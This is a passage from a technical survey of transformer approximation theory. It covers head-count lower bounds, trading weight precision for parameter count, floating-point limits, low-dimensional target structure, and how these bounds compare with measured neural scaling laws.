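Yu and colleagues study targets that retrieve D separate features from a sequence and combine them. Feature i is the minimum of a function fᵢ over a chosen set of at least a quarter of the sequence's tokens. A final function F₀ turns the D features into the output. For example, D = 2 for the sum of the largest and smallest numbers in a sequence. They call D the intrinsic dimension of the task and prove that D doesn't depend on how one writes the target, provided that D is small compared with the square root of the sequence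 length.

With D heads of size two, a single-layer transformer can give each feature its own head. In the example, one head finds the maximum and the other the minimum. The transformer then needs at most a constant times ε^(−γ) parameters, where γ reflects how hard the functions fᵢ and F₀ are to approximate with an ordinary two-layer network. The exponent does not depend on the sequence length n, although the constant does.

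With h heads of size m, where h is less than D, the number of parameters must be at least of order ε^(−k), where

k = (n/4 − h − D + 1) / ((m + 1)h + 1) − 1.

For fixed h and m, the exponent k grows linearly with n, so the number of parameters grows exponentially with sequence length. For the maximum-plus-minimum task with one head of size two, k is 4.75 at 100 tokens, and an error of 0.1 requires on the order of 56,000 parameters. At 1,000 tokens, k is 61.

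The proof works because a few heads of fixed size can pass on only a few numbers about the whole sequence. If there are fewer heads than features, then for at least one fᵢ, no head is dedicated to the inputs near its minimum. Yu and colleagues construct many sequences that differ only in tokens from such a region. Because the attention output has few dimensions, two of these sequences must have very similar attention outputs, just as a million points in a unit square always include two within 0.0015 of each other. These two outputs differ by at most about ε^(k+1), but the target values differ by at least 3ε, so the feed-forward network after the attention layer needs a slope of order ε^(−k).

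Steepness forces a network to be large only if its weights are small. Yu and colleagues assume a two-layer feed-forward network with weights between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit can add only a limited amount to the slope. Allowing weights between −R and R reduces the number of units their calculation requires by a factor of R². In the 100-token example, a single hidden unit with weights of about 240 could supply the slope. A deeper feed-forward network could also be steep with small weights, because slopes multiply from one layer to the next. In either case, the proof no longer rules out a small network, though this doesn't show that one would work.

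The theorem also assumes a single attention layer, no layer normalization, uniform error, and functions fᵢ that each have one well-defined minimum in a different place. A larger head weakens the bound, since m appears in the denominator of k. If a single head has room for the entire sequence (m ≥ n·d), it can copy all the tokens to the feed-forward network, and the number of parameters again does not grow exponentially with n. For 32 heads of size 64 and a task with D = 33, k is positive only for sequences of more than 8,580 tokens. For the running example, with four tokens, k is negative for every choice of heads.

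He and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first lower bound for transformers, but this overlooks the 2025 result of Yu and colleagues. The bound by He and colleagues is the first in this literature for the Hölder class and for networks of any depth, and it places no limit on the weights. Yu and colleagues claim the first rigorous bound showing that too few heads make the parameter count exponential in sequence length, in a network with nonlinear embedding and feed-forward layers. However, they cite a 2024 result by Amsel and colleagues that a low-rank attention layer can need exponentially many heads.

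### The head-count experiments

Yu and colleagues tested the prediction on an artificial task with D = 4. Each token is a list of four random numbers, and the target is a sum of four maxima over the sequence, each in a different direction. They trained single-layer transformers with one to five heads on 8,000 sequences of a fixed length, which they varied between 8 and 128 tokens. With fewer than four heads, the error grew with sequence length. With four or more, it hardly depended on length, and with exactly four it fell to about one part in a million. The pattern was similar when they kept the total size of the heads at about 32, so the improvement did not come only from a larger network.

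The experiment agrees with the theorem in direction, but it does not test the formula. In the runs with a total size of about 32, k is negative for one, two and three heads even at 128 tokens, so the theorem sets no lower limit for those networks. They did worse than the networks with four heads for reasons the bound does not cover, possibly including the difficulty of training.

They also looked for the same transition on real data. In a text-retrieval task built from MS MARCO, a two-layer transformer had to pick the right passage from up to 64. With fewer than about 12 heads per layer, its training accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew. A four-layer model showed a similar change at about ten heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The size of each head was fixed, so models with more heads were also wider. No one knows the intrinsic dimension of either task independently.

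This reading of the numbers also conflicts with Yu and colleagues' own conjecture that deeper networks need at least D heads in total across all layers. By that rule, four layers of ten heads would suggest an intrinsic dimension of about 40 for CIFAR-10, but the paper takes it to be 10. There is not yet a proof for several layers that would show whether the number of heads per layer or the total matters.

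## Can more precise weights take the place of more parameters?

The lower bounds in the previous section limit the number of parameters but let each parameter be any real number. A real number has infinitely many digits, so one parameter can hold a table of any length.

Take the ten-step staircase for x²/2. Cut to two decimals, the heights of its steps are 0.00, 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.40. A single number can hold them all:

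0.00000204081218243240

The input 0.79 lies on the eighth step. Multiplying the number by 10¹⁶ and keeping the last two digits before the decimal point gives 24, so the height is 0.24, within 0.1 of the true value, 0.312. Using more steps requires more digits but no more parameters.

Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give a formula with only three parameters that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0,1]:

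θ₁ · cos(θ₂ · cos(⌊θ₃x⌋))

The parameter θ₃ sets the number of steps, and rounding θ₃x down gives the number of the step containing x. The inner cosine turns the step numbers into values that are linearly independent over the rationals, so choosing a suitable large θ₂ can produce almost any list of angles, and therefore almost any list of step heights. A parameter count therefore means little unless the size or precision of each parameter is also limited.

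### How many bits a target takes

If the weights of a network take m bits in total, the network has at most 2^m settings and can compute at most 2^m functions. If two targets differ by more than 2ε somewhere, no function is within ε of both, so each target needs its own setting.

In the running example, each of the 65,536 cells holds one of the steeper pyramids from the previous section. Each pyramid is 0.125 high and can point up or down, which gives 2^65,536 possible targets. Any two targets differ by 0.25 at the center of some cell, so no single setting of the weights can come within 0.1 of both. A network that can come within 0.1 of any target on every input, by changing only its weights, therefore needs at least 65,536 bits of weights, or 8 kilobytes.

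A target with one output number can be described by cutting the cube into ten cells per side and rounding the target's value at each center to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Along a path that visits every cell by moving between neighbors, the target changes by at most 0.1 per step, so the rounded value rises by 0.1, falls by 0.1 or stays the same. Recording each change takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so about 1.6 × 10⁸ bits, or 20 megabytes, are enough for all 10⁸ cells. The error is at most 0.1, with up to 0.05 from the distance to the center and up to 0.05 from the rounding.

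Both counts grow at the same rate as ε shrinks, so describing an arbitrary Hölder function to within ε takes Θ(ε^(−d₀/α)) bits. Li and colleagues prove the lower bound for average error too, by keeping only bump patterns that differ from each other in at least an eighth of the cells. Enough patterns remain to give the same exponent. The limit applies to every method of turning bits into functions since, as Mao and Xu show, the best worst-case error with m bits equals the smallest radius at which 2^m balls cover the class of targets.

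For the running example, this argument rules out a single 38-parameter block with 32-bit weights, which the VC dimension could not. The block holds 1,216 bits, but the task requires at least 65,536, so any network with 32-bit weights needs at least 2,048 parameters to keep the error below 0.1 on every input.

It also shows how some earlier theorems manage with fewer parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato's network memorizes labels for the 4 × 10⁸ tokens of the grid with about 20,000 parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Yes/no labels for that many tokens contain 4 × 10⁸ bits, so the parameters must hold about 20,000 bits each. Wei, Chen and Ma make the same point in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* about an earlier memorization theorem for feed-forward networks, and warn that infinite precision can misleadingly inflate expressive power.

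For softmax transformers, the previous section left a gap between a lower bound of order 10² blocks and an upper bound of order 10⁸. A network with 10² parameters would need about a million bits per parameter. If the precision is fixed at 16 or 32 bits, the number of parameters must be of order ε^(−d₀/α), which has the same exponent as the upper bound. Lai and Sun reach that exponent with weights that grow only as powers of 1/ε, so a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε) should be enough for each weight. The exponent d₀/α therefore looks settled, up to logarithmic factors, for transformers with weights of ordinary precision.

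Using more bits per weight does little against the curse of dimensionality. In the section on definitions, Qwen's 2.4 trillion parameters, at one per cell, were enough to cover twelve inputs at an accuracy of 0.1. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 3.8 × 10¹³ bits, which is enough for thirteen inputs at 1.6 bits per cell.

### Trading width for bits or for size

If only the total number of bits matters, it should be possible to exchange parameters for precision. Li and colleagues prove that it is, for fully connected networks of fixed depth with a suitable activation function. If each weight has B bits, the worst-case average error is

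Θ((w²B)^(−α/d₀)).

At fixed depth, the number of weights is proportional to w², so the total number of bits is proportional to w²B. The formula holds for every width of at least 2d₀ + 3 and every B of at least 2. With B = 2, the weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. No activation function can improve on this rate.

If the weights can have any number of digits but none may exceed R in absolute value, the error is

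Θ((w² log(ewR))^(−α/d₀)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The size of the weights counts only through its logarithm, as the number of digits does.

In the running example, halving the error requires making the quantity in the inner brackets 256 times as large. To do this, a network of width 100 with 16-bit weights could either widen to 1,600 or increase its weights to 4,096 bits. If the weights are instead limited in size and R starts at 100, R would have to grow to about 10¹¹³³.

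With ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, more precise weights can replace parameters only to a limited extent. Along any straight line through the input space, a ReLU network of a given size computes a function with a limited number of straight pieces, whatever its weights, so it cannot exactly match a target that zigzags more often. Yarotsky's 2021 theorem similarly limits how often the output of a sigmoid or tanh network can oscillate. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, extra bits stop helping a ReLU network of fixed depth once B reaches a constant multiple of log w.

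Li and colleagues avoid this limit by using an activation function that contains a wave, the Dyadic-Triangular Activation (DTA). It equals 2^t − 1 for negative t and is a triangular wave for positive t, repeatedly rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Multiplying the input by 1,000 fits 1,000 times as many zigzags into the same interval without adding a unit.

A single wave unit can read a table from one whole number m. For a table with two entries, the DTA's exponential part turns the entry numbers 1 and 2 into the codes 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.794 and 2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.630. The unit multiplies the code by m, and its output, after rescaling, is

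4 · (distance from m · code to the nearest whole number) − 1.

With m = 27, the products are about 21.43 and 17.01, so the outputs are 0.72 and −0.96, roughly the table (1, −1). With m = 34, the outputs are −0.94 and 0.67, close to (−1, 1). With larger values of m, the decoder can approximate any table to any accuracy. For a table of M entries, its weights can reach 6 · (40M^(3/2)/ε)^M, so for a fixed ε their number of digits grows like M log M. A more elaborate decoder removes the logarithm from this growth by storing only the up, down or same steps between neighboring cells, as in the 20-megabyte description above.

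### A transformer of fixed size

The same decoder underlies the fixed-size transformer mentioned earlier. It has one softmax attention layer, with a single head of size two, between two feed-forward networks that use the DTA. For four tokens of two numbers, it has 394 parameters, including separate biases for each position. Li and colleagues prove that for every Hölder target and every ε up to 1/2, some setting of the weights brings the average error to at most ε, with

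log R ≤ C · ε^(−d₀/α),

where C does not depend on the target or on ε.

The network before the attention layer finds the grid cell of each token. In simplified form, suppose that each number has ten cells, so that a token's cell is a number from 0 to 99, and that the four tokens are in cells 37, 5, 81 and 22. The attention scores depend only on position, and their exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 100 : 10⁴ : 10⁶. The weighted sum, multiplied by the softmax denominator, is

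37 + 5 · 100 + 81 · 10⁴ + 22 · 10⁶ = 22,810,537.

Every token receives the same number, which identifies the whole sequence, and the last network uses it to look up the output in a table that its weights encode.

In the running example, log R is of order 10⁸ if constants are ignored, but the proof's own constants make it much larger. For a total average error of 0.1 over the eight outputs, the proof uses 256 cells per side and allows weights up to about e^(1.8 × 10²¹). Writing a weight that large in binary takes 2.6 × 10²¹ digits, or about 320 million terabytes. A sharper proof could reduce the constant but probably not the exponent. For fully connected networks of fixed size, Li and colleagues prove that log R must be at least of order ε^(−d₀/α) with any Hölder-continuous activation function.

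### What large weights cost

Weights like these are extremely sensitive. Changing m from 27 to 28 in the two-entry table changes the outputs from (0.72, −0.96) to (−0.11, 0.44), which no longer resembles the table. In a network with one parameter per cell, an error in one parameter spoils one cell, but here an error in the last digit spoils every entry. For DTA networks with L hidden layers, Li and colleagues bound the change in the output by

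(8(d₀ + 1)²(w + 1)R)^L × (largest change in any weight).

To guarantee a given accuracy from this formula, one has to store each weight to a number of digits proportional to L · log R, which is why log R plays the same role as B.

The first universality proof has large weights for another reason, the factor λ that sharpens softmax into hardmax, which is about 460 in the two-token example. A factor of 460 adds only nine binary digits, but a larger λ also makes the head's switch at the offset 0.25, from returning the minimum to returning the maximum, more abrupt. If one token is exactly at 0.25 and the other at 0.5, moving the offset by 0.001 changes the layer's result by about 0.07, most of a grid cell. Rounding keeps most inputs at grid points, well away from the switch, but not those in the narrow strips between cells. The fixed-size transformer uses the exponentials in softmax directly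 and does not need this sharpening, so its enormous weights come from the table.

Large weights also affect how much data a network needs. For fully connected networks of fixed depth, Li and colleagues bound the mean squared error after fitting N examples by a constant times

(approximation error)² + w² log(eNwR)/N.

Multiplying the weights by 460 adds only about 6 to the logarithm. Even a network with extreme weights needs no more data than the wider network it replaces. In the running example, reaching a mean squared error of 0.01 takes about 10¹⁰ examples, ignoring constants, both for a DTA network about 3,300 units wide with weights of at most 1 and for one 19 units wide with 120,000-digit weights. However, nobody has a practical way to fit 120,000-digit weights as closely as the bound assumes.

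Wei and colleagues use a definition of approximation that accounts for the need for data. It requires that the family contain a good network and that the network minimizing a suitable loss on a finite sample also be good. Their estimate of the sample size grows with the square of the ratio between the total size of the weights and the margin, which is the smallest change in the weights that makes an answer wrong. For a table packed into one k-digit number, that ratio is around 10^k, so this bound is useless there, though the logarithmic one still works. The bound does better for networks whose hidden values take only a few distinct levels. Wei and colleagues use it to prove that transformers can learn to imitate Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially in log T for a running time of T steps. Their construction needs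 precision of order log log T, while earlier ones needed at least log T.

### Arithmetic that rounds

The bit counts so far limit the precision of a network's stored weights but assume exact calculation, whereas computers round the result of every operation. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) study transformers whose weights, inputs and operations all use a floating-point format, which stores a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of leading digits. Since there are finitely many inputs, they ask whether a transformer can represent a function exactly.

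For short sequences, these transformers can represent every permutation equivariant function. For long enough sequences they cannot, although the theorems for real numbers hold at every length. They fail because repeated addition eventually stops changing the sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, a sum built by repeatedly adding 1 stops at 256, because 257 is not in the format and rounds back to 256.

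An attention head that gives 1,000 tokens equal scores should return 0.5 if 500 of them have the value 1 and the rest 0. In a number format where a running sum of ones stops growing at 256, it returns 1 instead. Softmax divides each token's exponential, which is 1, by the sum of the exponentials, so each token gets a weight of 1/256 instead of 1/1,000. Adding 1/256 five hundred times then gives 1, because that sum also stops growing. The head would return 1 for any number of ones from 256 to 1,000. In the 32-bit format, a sum of ones stops growing only at 16,777,216, so the length at which this matters depends heavily on the format in which software adds up the terms.

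Rounding also breaks permutation equivariance. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but (1 + 1) + 256 is 258, so the sum can depend on the order of the tokens. Only the first two tokens are interchangeable, because a + b always equals b + a. Park and colleagues use this to show that, when all tokens are different, a transformer without positional encoding can represent functions that depend on the order of the third and later tokens. Adding a positional encoding can lose information. If the encoding adds 1 to a token, the values 0.001 and 0.002 both become 1 in bfloat16, and no later layer can distinguish them. Park and colleagues' theorem for short sequences allows any number of blocks, so it gives no size bound.

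*Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) shows that a single bit of precision can determine whether a one-layer softmax transformer can solve a task, in this case deciding whether two strings of zeros and ones are equal. For every p, there is a version of the task, with strings of roughly 2p bits, that such a transformer can solve with p bits of fixed-point precision but not with p − 1. In fixed-point arithmetic, the representable numbers are evenly spaced. The solution uses both parts of the softmax average, comparing the first halves of the strings in the numerator and the second halves in the denominator.

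The impossibility proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. If each person holds one string, they must exchange about as many bits as a string contains to decide with certainty whether the strings are equal. An attention layer that worked with too little precision would let them do it with fewer, so no such layer can exist. Earlier bounds of this kind set a minimum for the product of the number of heads, their size and the precision, so a wider layer can probably make up for lower precision here too.

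Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why models lose accuracy when they are stored at lower precision. They cite an experiment in which BERT, an early transformer language model, fell from 84.06% to 79.61% on a set of language tasks after its activations were reduced to 8 bits. The link is loose because those tasks involve judging whether sentences mean the same thing, not comparing strings bit by bit. Also, further training at low precision sometimes restores the lost accuracy, but no training can undo the loss in the theorem.

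## What kinds of target function are cheap to approximate?

The exponent d₀/α comes from the hardest functions in the Hölder class, and more precise weights do not remove it. For 1,000 tokens of 8,192 numbers each, d₀ is about eight million. Yet transformers of practical size predict text well from inputs that long, so their targets must be far easier than the worst case. Mathematicians have proposed several kinds of structure that make a target easier to approximate, and most of them replace d₀ in the exponent with a much smaller number.

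### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

A 28 × 28 pixel photograph consists of 784 numbers. If photographs of one object on a turntable differ only in the turntable's angle, they all lie on a closed curve inside the 784-dimensional cube. Curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called manifolds. The manifold's dimension, k, is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is 1 in this example.

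A k-dimensional manifold passes through only about δ^(−k) of the grid cells of width δ. A network that only needs to be accurate on the manifold can ignore the other cells, so the usual calculation gives a network size of ε^(−k/α) instead of ε^(−d₀/α). *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) proves that transformers achieve this rate in uniform error. The proof covers the manifold with overlapping, nearly flat patches. For each patch, one part of the network converts the input to k coordinates and approximates the target from them, while another part checks whether the input lies in the patch. The network multiplies the two results and adds up the products over all patches.

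The table compares data of intrinsic dimension 8 with data that can vary freely in 1,000 dimensions. It omits constants and uses α = 1 except where stated.

| | k = 8 | d₀ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Size for ε = 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Size for ε = 0.1 at α = 1/2 | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| Increase in size that halves the error | 256 times | 10³⁰¹ times |
| Error that 2.4 trillion parameters guarantee | 0.028 | 0.97 |

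At α = 1, current models are large enough for k = 8, but at α = 1/2 the required size is about 4,000 times the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8. The size also depends on constants, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that these can depend on d₀ and on the manifold's volume and reach. The reach is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and a tightly folded curve has a very small reach.

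A curve could wind through all 10⁸ cells of the running example, from the center of one cell to the center of the next. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, so the formula gives a size of 10 for ε = 0.1. But the curve is about 10⁷ units long, and cutting it into pieces of length 0.1 gives 10⁸ pieces, as many as the grid has cells. The low dimension helps only at finer accuracy. At ε = 0.001, the curve has 10¹⁰ pieces and the grid has 10²⁴ cells.

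Shi and Labate (2026), in *Dimension-independent Approximations on Low-dimensional Manifolds using Transformers*, removed d₀ from the constant by compressing the input with a single linear map that nearly preserves distances on the manifold. The exponent then contains an effective dimension that depends on k and on the shape of the manifold. When they placed a circle in spaces of 2 to 512 dimensions, the error hardly changed. They note that their proof and Havrilla and Liao's both replace softmax with a ReLU, which allows a head to ignore a token completely.

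Noise is a more basic problem, because random sensor noise in each photograph moves the photographs off the curve and spreads them over a region with all 784 dimensions. Takakura and Suzuki (2023), in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, made this objection to manifold theorems in general. Shen, Havrilla and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds*, answered it by moving the assumption from the data to the target. The inputs may lie anywhere within a tube around the manifold, as long as the target depends only on the nearest point of the manifold. A noisy photograph and its clean version must therefore have the same right answer.

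The network has O(d₀·ε^(−k/α)) attention heads per block and as many internal tokens. For d₀ = 1,000, k = 8 and α = 1, that is about 10¹¹ at ε = 0.1. The noise must stay below the manifold's reach, so it must be very small if the manifold is tightly folded. This network also uses ReLU attention.

### Inputs that matter unequally

Takakura and Suzuki themselves let the inputs vary freely and assume that the target depends strongly on only a few of them. Input i has its own smoothness aᵢ, and a larger value means that the target changes more gently with that input. With W parameters, the average error falls as W^(−a*), up to logarithmic factors, where

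1/a* = 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + 1/a₃ + …

If eight inputs all have smoothness α, then a* = α/8, and the formula gives the usual size of ε^(−8/α). But if the smoothness doubles from one input to the next (1, 2, 4, 8, ...), the sum of the reciprocals never exceeds 2, even for infinitely many inputs. The size is then ε^(−2), or 100 at ε = 0.1. The logarithmic factors raise this to about 12,000, not counting constants.

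This version is called anisotropic smoothness. A stricter version, mixed smoothness, also limits how fast the target can vary in several inputs at once. Suppose the target has smoothness 1 in each of two inputs, and one of its components oscillates about eight times along both. That component's size can be up to 1/8 under the anisotropic condition but only 1/64 under the mixed one. Under mixed smoothness, a* is the smallest aᵢ.

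The theorem requires the target's smoothness to grow quickly enough from one input to the next and with distance along the sequence, so distant tokens must matter less. Shifting the input must also shift the target's output by the same amount.

The important words in real text are not always in the same places, so Takakura and Suzuki proved a second theorem in which the ranking of tokens by importance depends on the input. The first layer of their network estimates each token's importance, and later layers select the important tokens one at a time, using positional codes to keep track of those already chosen. The rate stays the same if the importance scores are smooth and differ by a minimum amount.

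In an experiment meant to support the assumption that few inputs matter, parts of two photographs of zebras were hidden from a trained image model. The model still gave the correct class a high probability with about 90% of the image hidden. But the hidden patches were chosen to keep that probability high, so the result shows that a small part of the image can be enough for the model to classify it, not that the rest has little influence. Two photographs are also very little evidence, and the test doesn't measure smoothness.

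### Dependence between positions

The structure can also lie in how tokens relate to one another. Jiang and Li (2023), in *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, studied a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of fixed length. They showed that, once a positional encoding has separated the tokens, every continuous target has the form

output at position t = F( Σₛ softmax[ρ(xₜ, ·)]ₛ · f(xₛ) ).

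Here ρ(u, v) is a score for how much a token u draws on a token v. Like a matrix, ρ has a singular value decomposition, a sum of terms σⱼ·φⱼ(u)·ψⱼ(v) with decreasing weights σⱼ. A head of size m takes a dot product of m terms, so it can reproduce the m terms of this sum with the largest weights. For example, cos(u − v) = cos u · cos v + sin u · sin v, so a head of size 2 computes it exactly if the previous layer supplies the sines and cosines.

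If σⱼ falls as j^(−q), with q above 1/2, the attention part of the error bound falls as m^(−(2q−1)). This exponent does not depend on the sequence length, but the whole bound is multiplied by n².

However, the theorem leaves much of the difficulty to the feed-forward networks, which must approximate F and f. Jiang and Li assume a known rate for that step. In the general form, F takes 2d₀ + 1 inputs, which is 17 in the running example, compared with eight for the original target. The theorem therefore helps only if the target also has a form in which F and f are simple.

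Jiang and Li trained image transformers with different head sizes m on CIFAR-10 and found that the training error fell as m^(−0.27). At that rate, halving the error takes a head 13 times as large. They take the decline as a sign of low-rank structure, but it is slow, and training error also depends on how well training worked.

Their other experiments compare transformers with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. Rearranging all inputs in the same fixed way hardly affected the transformers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 98% to 96%, and the score on English–German translation went from 26.85 to 25.91. On an artificial task, the same kind of change raised the recurrent network's error from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.036. Blending neighboring tokens raised the transformer's error tenfold but hardly changed the recurrent network's. These results fit the conclusion of *A Brief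 Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023) that each architecture is efficient for targets that resemble its own structure.

### Predicting the next token

None of these theorems starts from text. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, did so by proposing a statistical model of documents. Some structure is necessary, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million possible pairs, and most of them never appear in any one document. In their model, the probability that the next token is v is proportional to

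exp[ g(last r₁ tokens) · φ₁(v) + h(last r₂ tokens) · φ₂(v) ].

φ₁ turns each token into a short list of p₁ numbers, and φ₂ turns it into a short list of p₂ numbers. The function g is the same for all documents and represents general patterns of the language, while h differs between documents and represents the context, such as a scene set in a bar, where "ordered a" probably leads to a drink.

The network has to store g in its weights. Apart from the embedding tables, this part of the excess loss falls as W^(−2α/(p₁r₁)), the usual Hölder rate for squared error with p₁r₁ in place of d₀. If g depends on two tokens, each represented by four numbers, the dimension p₁r₁ is 8, however long the document is.

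The network cannot store h because every document has a new one, so it estimates h from the document, using the same kind of weighted average that Hsu and Lai's prompts encode. With p₂ = 3, r₂ = 1 and a Lipschitz h, this part of the loss falls as n^(−1/2), so making the document 100 times as long reduces it by a factor of ten.

Kong and colleagues present the model as a starting point, not as a way to generate text. In real text, most tokens have almost no chance of coming next, but the model's functions are bounded, so its probabilities can't differ that much. The constants p₁, p₂, r₁ and r₂ are unknown, so the theorem does not give an exponent for English.

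### From size bounds to scaling laws

Researchers have found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters. They call such regularities scaling laws. Approximation theorems also give power laws, which suggests a way to compare the two.

If a network with W parameters has an error of W^(−α/k), its squared error is W^(−2α/k), so with enough data the scaling exponent for model size should be 2α/k. The exponent for the number of training examples, with a network of suitable size, is 2α/(2α + k). If α = 1 and k = 8, the exponents are 0.25 for size and 0.2 for data, so 16 times as many parameters halve the squared error. With 1,000 in place of k, the exponent for size is 0.002, and halving the squared error takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many parameters. Measured exponents for language models range from about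 0.07 to 0.34, far above what the full input dimension would give.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their feed-forward networks, the experts, for each token. In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) derived the same exponent 2α/k for these models, but counted only the parameters active for a given token. The proof assumes that the router, which chooses the experts, can divide the manifold into suitable regions. Zoubeirou a Mayaki describes the bounds as a conservative baseline, not a prediction of how training behaves.

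### How well do the predictions match?

Havrilla and Liao tested the data exponent by training language models with 125 million parameters on different amounts of OpenWebText (web pages), the SQL part of The Stack (computer code) and TinyStories (simple synthetic stories). To estimate k, they took a trained model's final-layer vectors for a sample of tokens and measured the distances from each vector to its 20 nearest neighbors. This works because, in k dimensions, the number of neighbors within a distance r grows as r^k. The estimates ranged from about 13 to 20.

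The measured data exponents lay between 0.1 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. TinyStories had the largest measured exponent and a lower estimated dimension than the other two datasets, as the theory predicts. But this is a weak test, because guessing 0.125 every time would have been within 0.025 of each measurement. An estimated dimension of 15.56 predicts an exponent of 0.114, and exponents within 0.02 of that correspond to dimensions from about 13 to 19. The prediction also assumes α = 1. With α = 1/2, the same dimension would predict 0.06.

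The predictions for model size were less accurate. Havrilla and Liao write that these predictions were too low, but their prediction for GPT-2 was too high. The measured exponent is 0.076, while a dimension of 15.56 for OpenWebText gives a predicted exponent of 0.129. They suggest that the largest models may have had too little training and that the unpredictability of text may distort the comparison.

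No model can reduce the loss to zero, because several next words are often possible. If only the part of the loss above this floor follows a power law, a power law fitted to the whole loss has a smaller exponent. When a third of the loss is reducible, a true exponent of 0.3 appears as 0.1. The GPT-2 figure, from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, comes from a formula without a floor. The 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and found an exponent of 0.34 for model size.

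*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) instead calculates the dimension from the measured exponent, as 2 divided by the exponent. This gives about 5.7 for the Chinchilla models and about 26 for the GPT-2 exponent. The paper attributes the difference to Kaplan and colleagues' large models being undertrained. The two values lie on either side of Havrilla and Liao's estimates. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters by the GPT-2 exponent, while halving the reducible part of the loss takes about eight times as many by the Chinchilla exponent.

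The two formulas can also be checked without estimating k. If both are right, a size exponent of a implies a data exponent of a/(1 + a). This gives 0.070 for GPT-2, where the measured value is 0.095, and 0.25 for Chinchilla, where the measured value is 0.28. Conversely, Chinchilla's data exponent implies a size exponent of 0.39, not the 0.33 that Havrilla and Liao print, and the measured value is 0.34. The agreement is fair, but this check tests only the relation between the two exponents, not whether intrinsic dimension causes them.

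### A test with known dimensions

Nobody knows the true intrinsic dimension of text. Yan, Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in *Neural Scaling Laws of Transformer Operator Network* (September 2026) by generating their own data. They studied operator learning, where a model maps one function to another, such as the initial shape of a wave to its shape at a later time. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of parameters that describe the initial shapes, and the researchers can choose this number.

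The theorem gives a size of ε^(−s), up to logarithmic factors, where s is k plus the dimensions of the functions' domains plus terms for smoothness. The mean squared error on N examples falls as N^(−2/(2+s)). For functions of one variable, s is at least k + 1, so the guaranteed rate is no faster than N^(−2/(3+k)).

They trained transformers on 32 to 1,024 examples of two equations: Burgers' equation, which describes a flow with friction, and the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation, which describes waves in shallow water.

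| Equation | k | Largest data exponent the theorem can guarantee | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 2 | 0.40 | 2.83 |
| Burgers | 8 | 0.18 | 2.51 |
| KdV | 4 | 0.29 | 2.10 |
| KdV | 8 | 0.18 | 1.47 |

For both equations, the error fell more slowly when k was larger, as the theorem predicts. But the measured exponents are at least seven times the guaranteed ones. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the error, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that the exponents match. The experiment also kept the network size fixed, so it did not test how many parameters are needed for a given accuracy.

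### The unknown class of real text

Another theory predicts how loss falls with data without using intrinsic dimension or smoothness. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured two decay rates in a text collection. The correlation between two tokens weakens as n^(−b), where n is the distance between them, and the uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as n^(−c), where n is the context length.

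With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn only from correlations stronger than that, which reach back about P^(1/(2b)) tokens. Using that much context brings the loss to within about P^(−c/(2b)) of its minimum. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this exponent closely matched the learning curves of small transformers trained on TinyStories and the Wikipedia-based WikiText. They had to estimate c from trained models, and got 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText. The theory covers the amount of data but not model size.

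Havrilla and Liao start from an entirely different point and also report a good match on TinyStories, so a match does not show what causes the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues write that no earlier theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of modern language models on natural text.

Nobody has established which class of functions next-token prediction on real text belongs to. Tokens are discrete, and Kong and colleagues point out that any function on a finite set extends to a Hölder function, so the smoothness of a text target has no meaning until someone chooses how to turn tokens into numbers. Havrilla and Liao estimated k from the vectors inside a trained network, so their estimates describe the network's representation of the text and change with the network. For The Pile, a large text collection, k rose from 15.56 with a model of 410 million parameters to 20.02 with one of 12.8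 billion.

Even a reliable value of k would give only an upper bound on the size. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* notes that a matching lower bound also depends on which input distributions one allows. For language models, then, the exponent that relates size to error is estimated empirically and has not been proved from the properties of text.

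## What changes when inputs are tokens and sequences grow longer?

The size bounds so far apply to inputs that vary continuously. A language model instead reads tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many inputs of any fixed length, and every function on them can be written as a table with one row per input.

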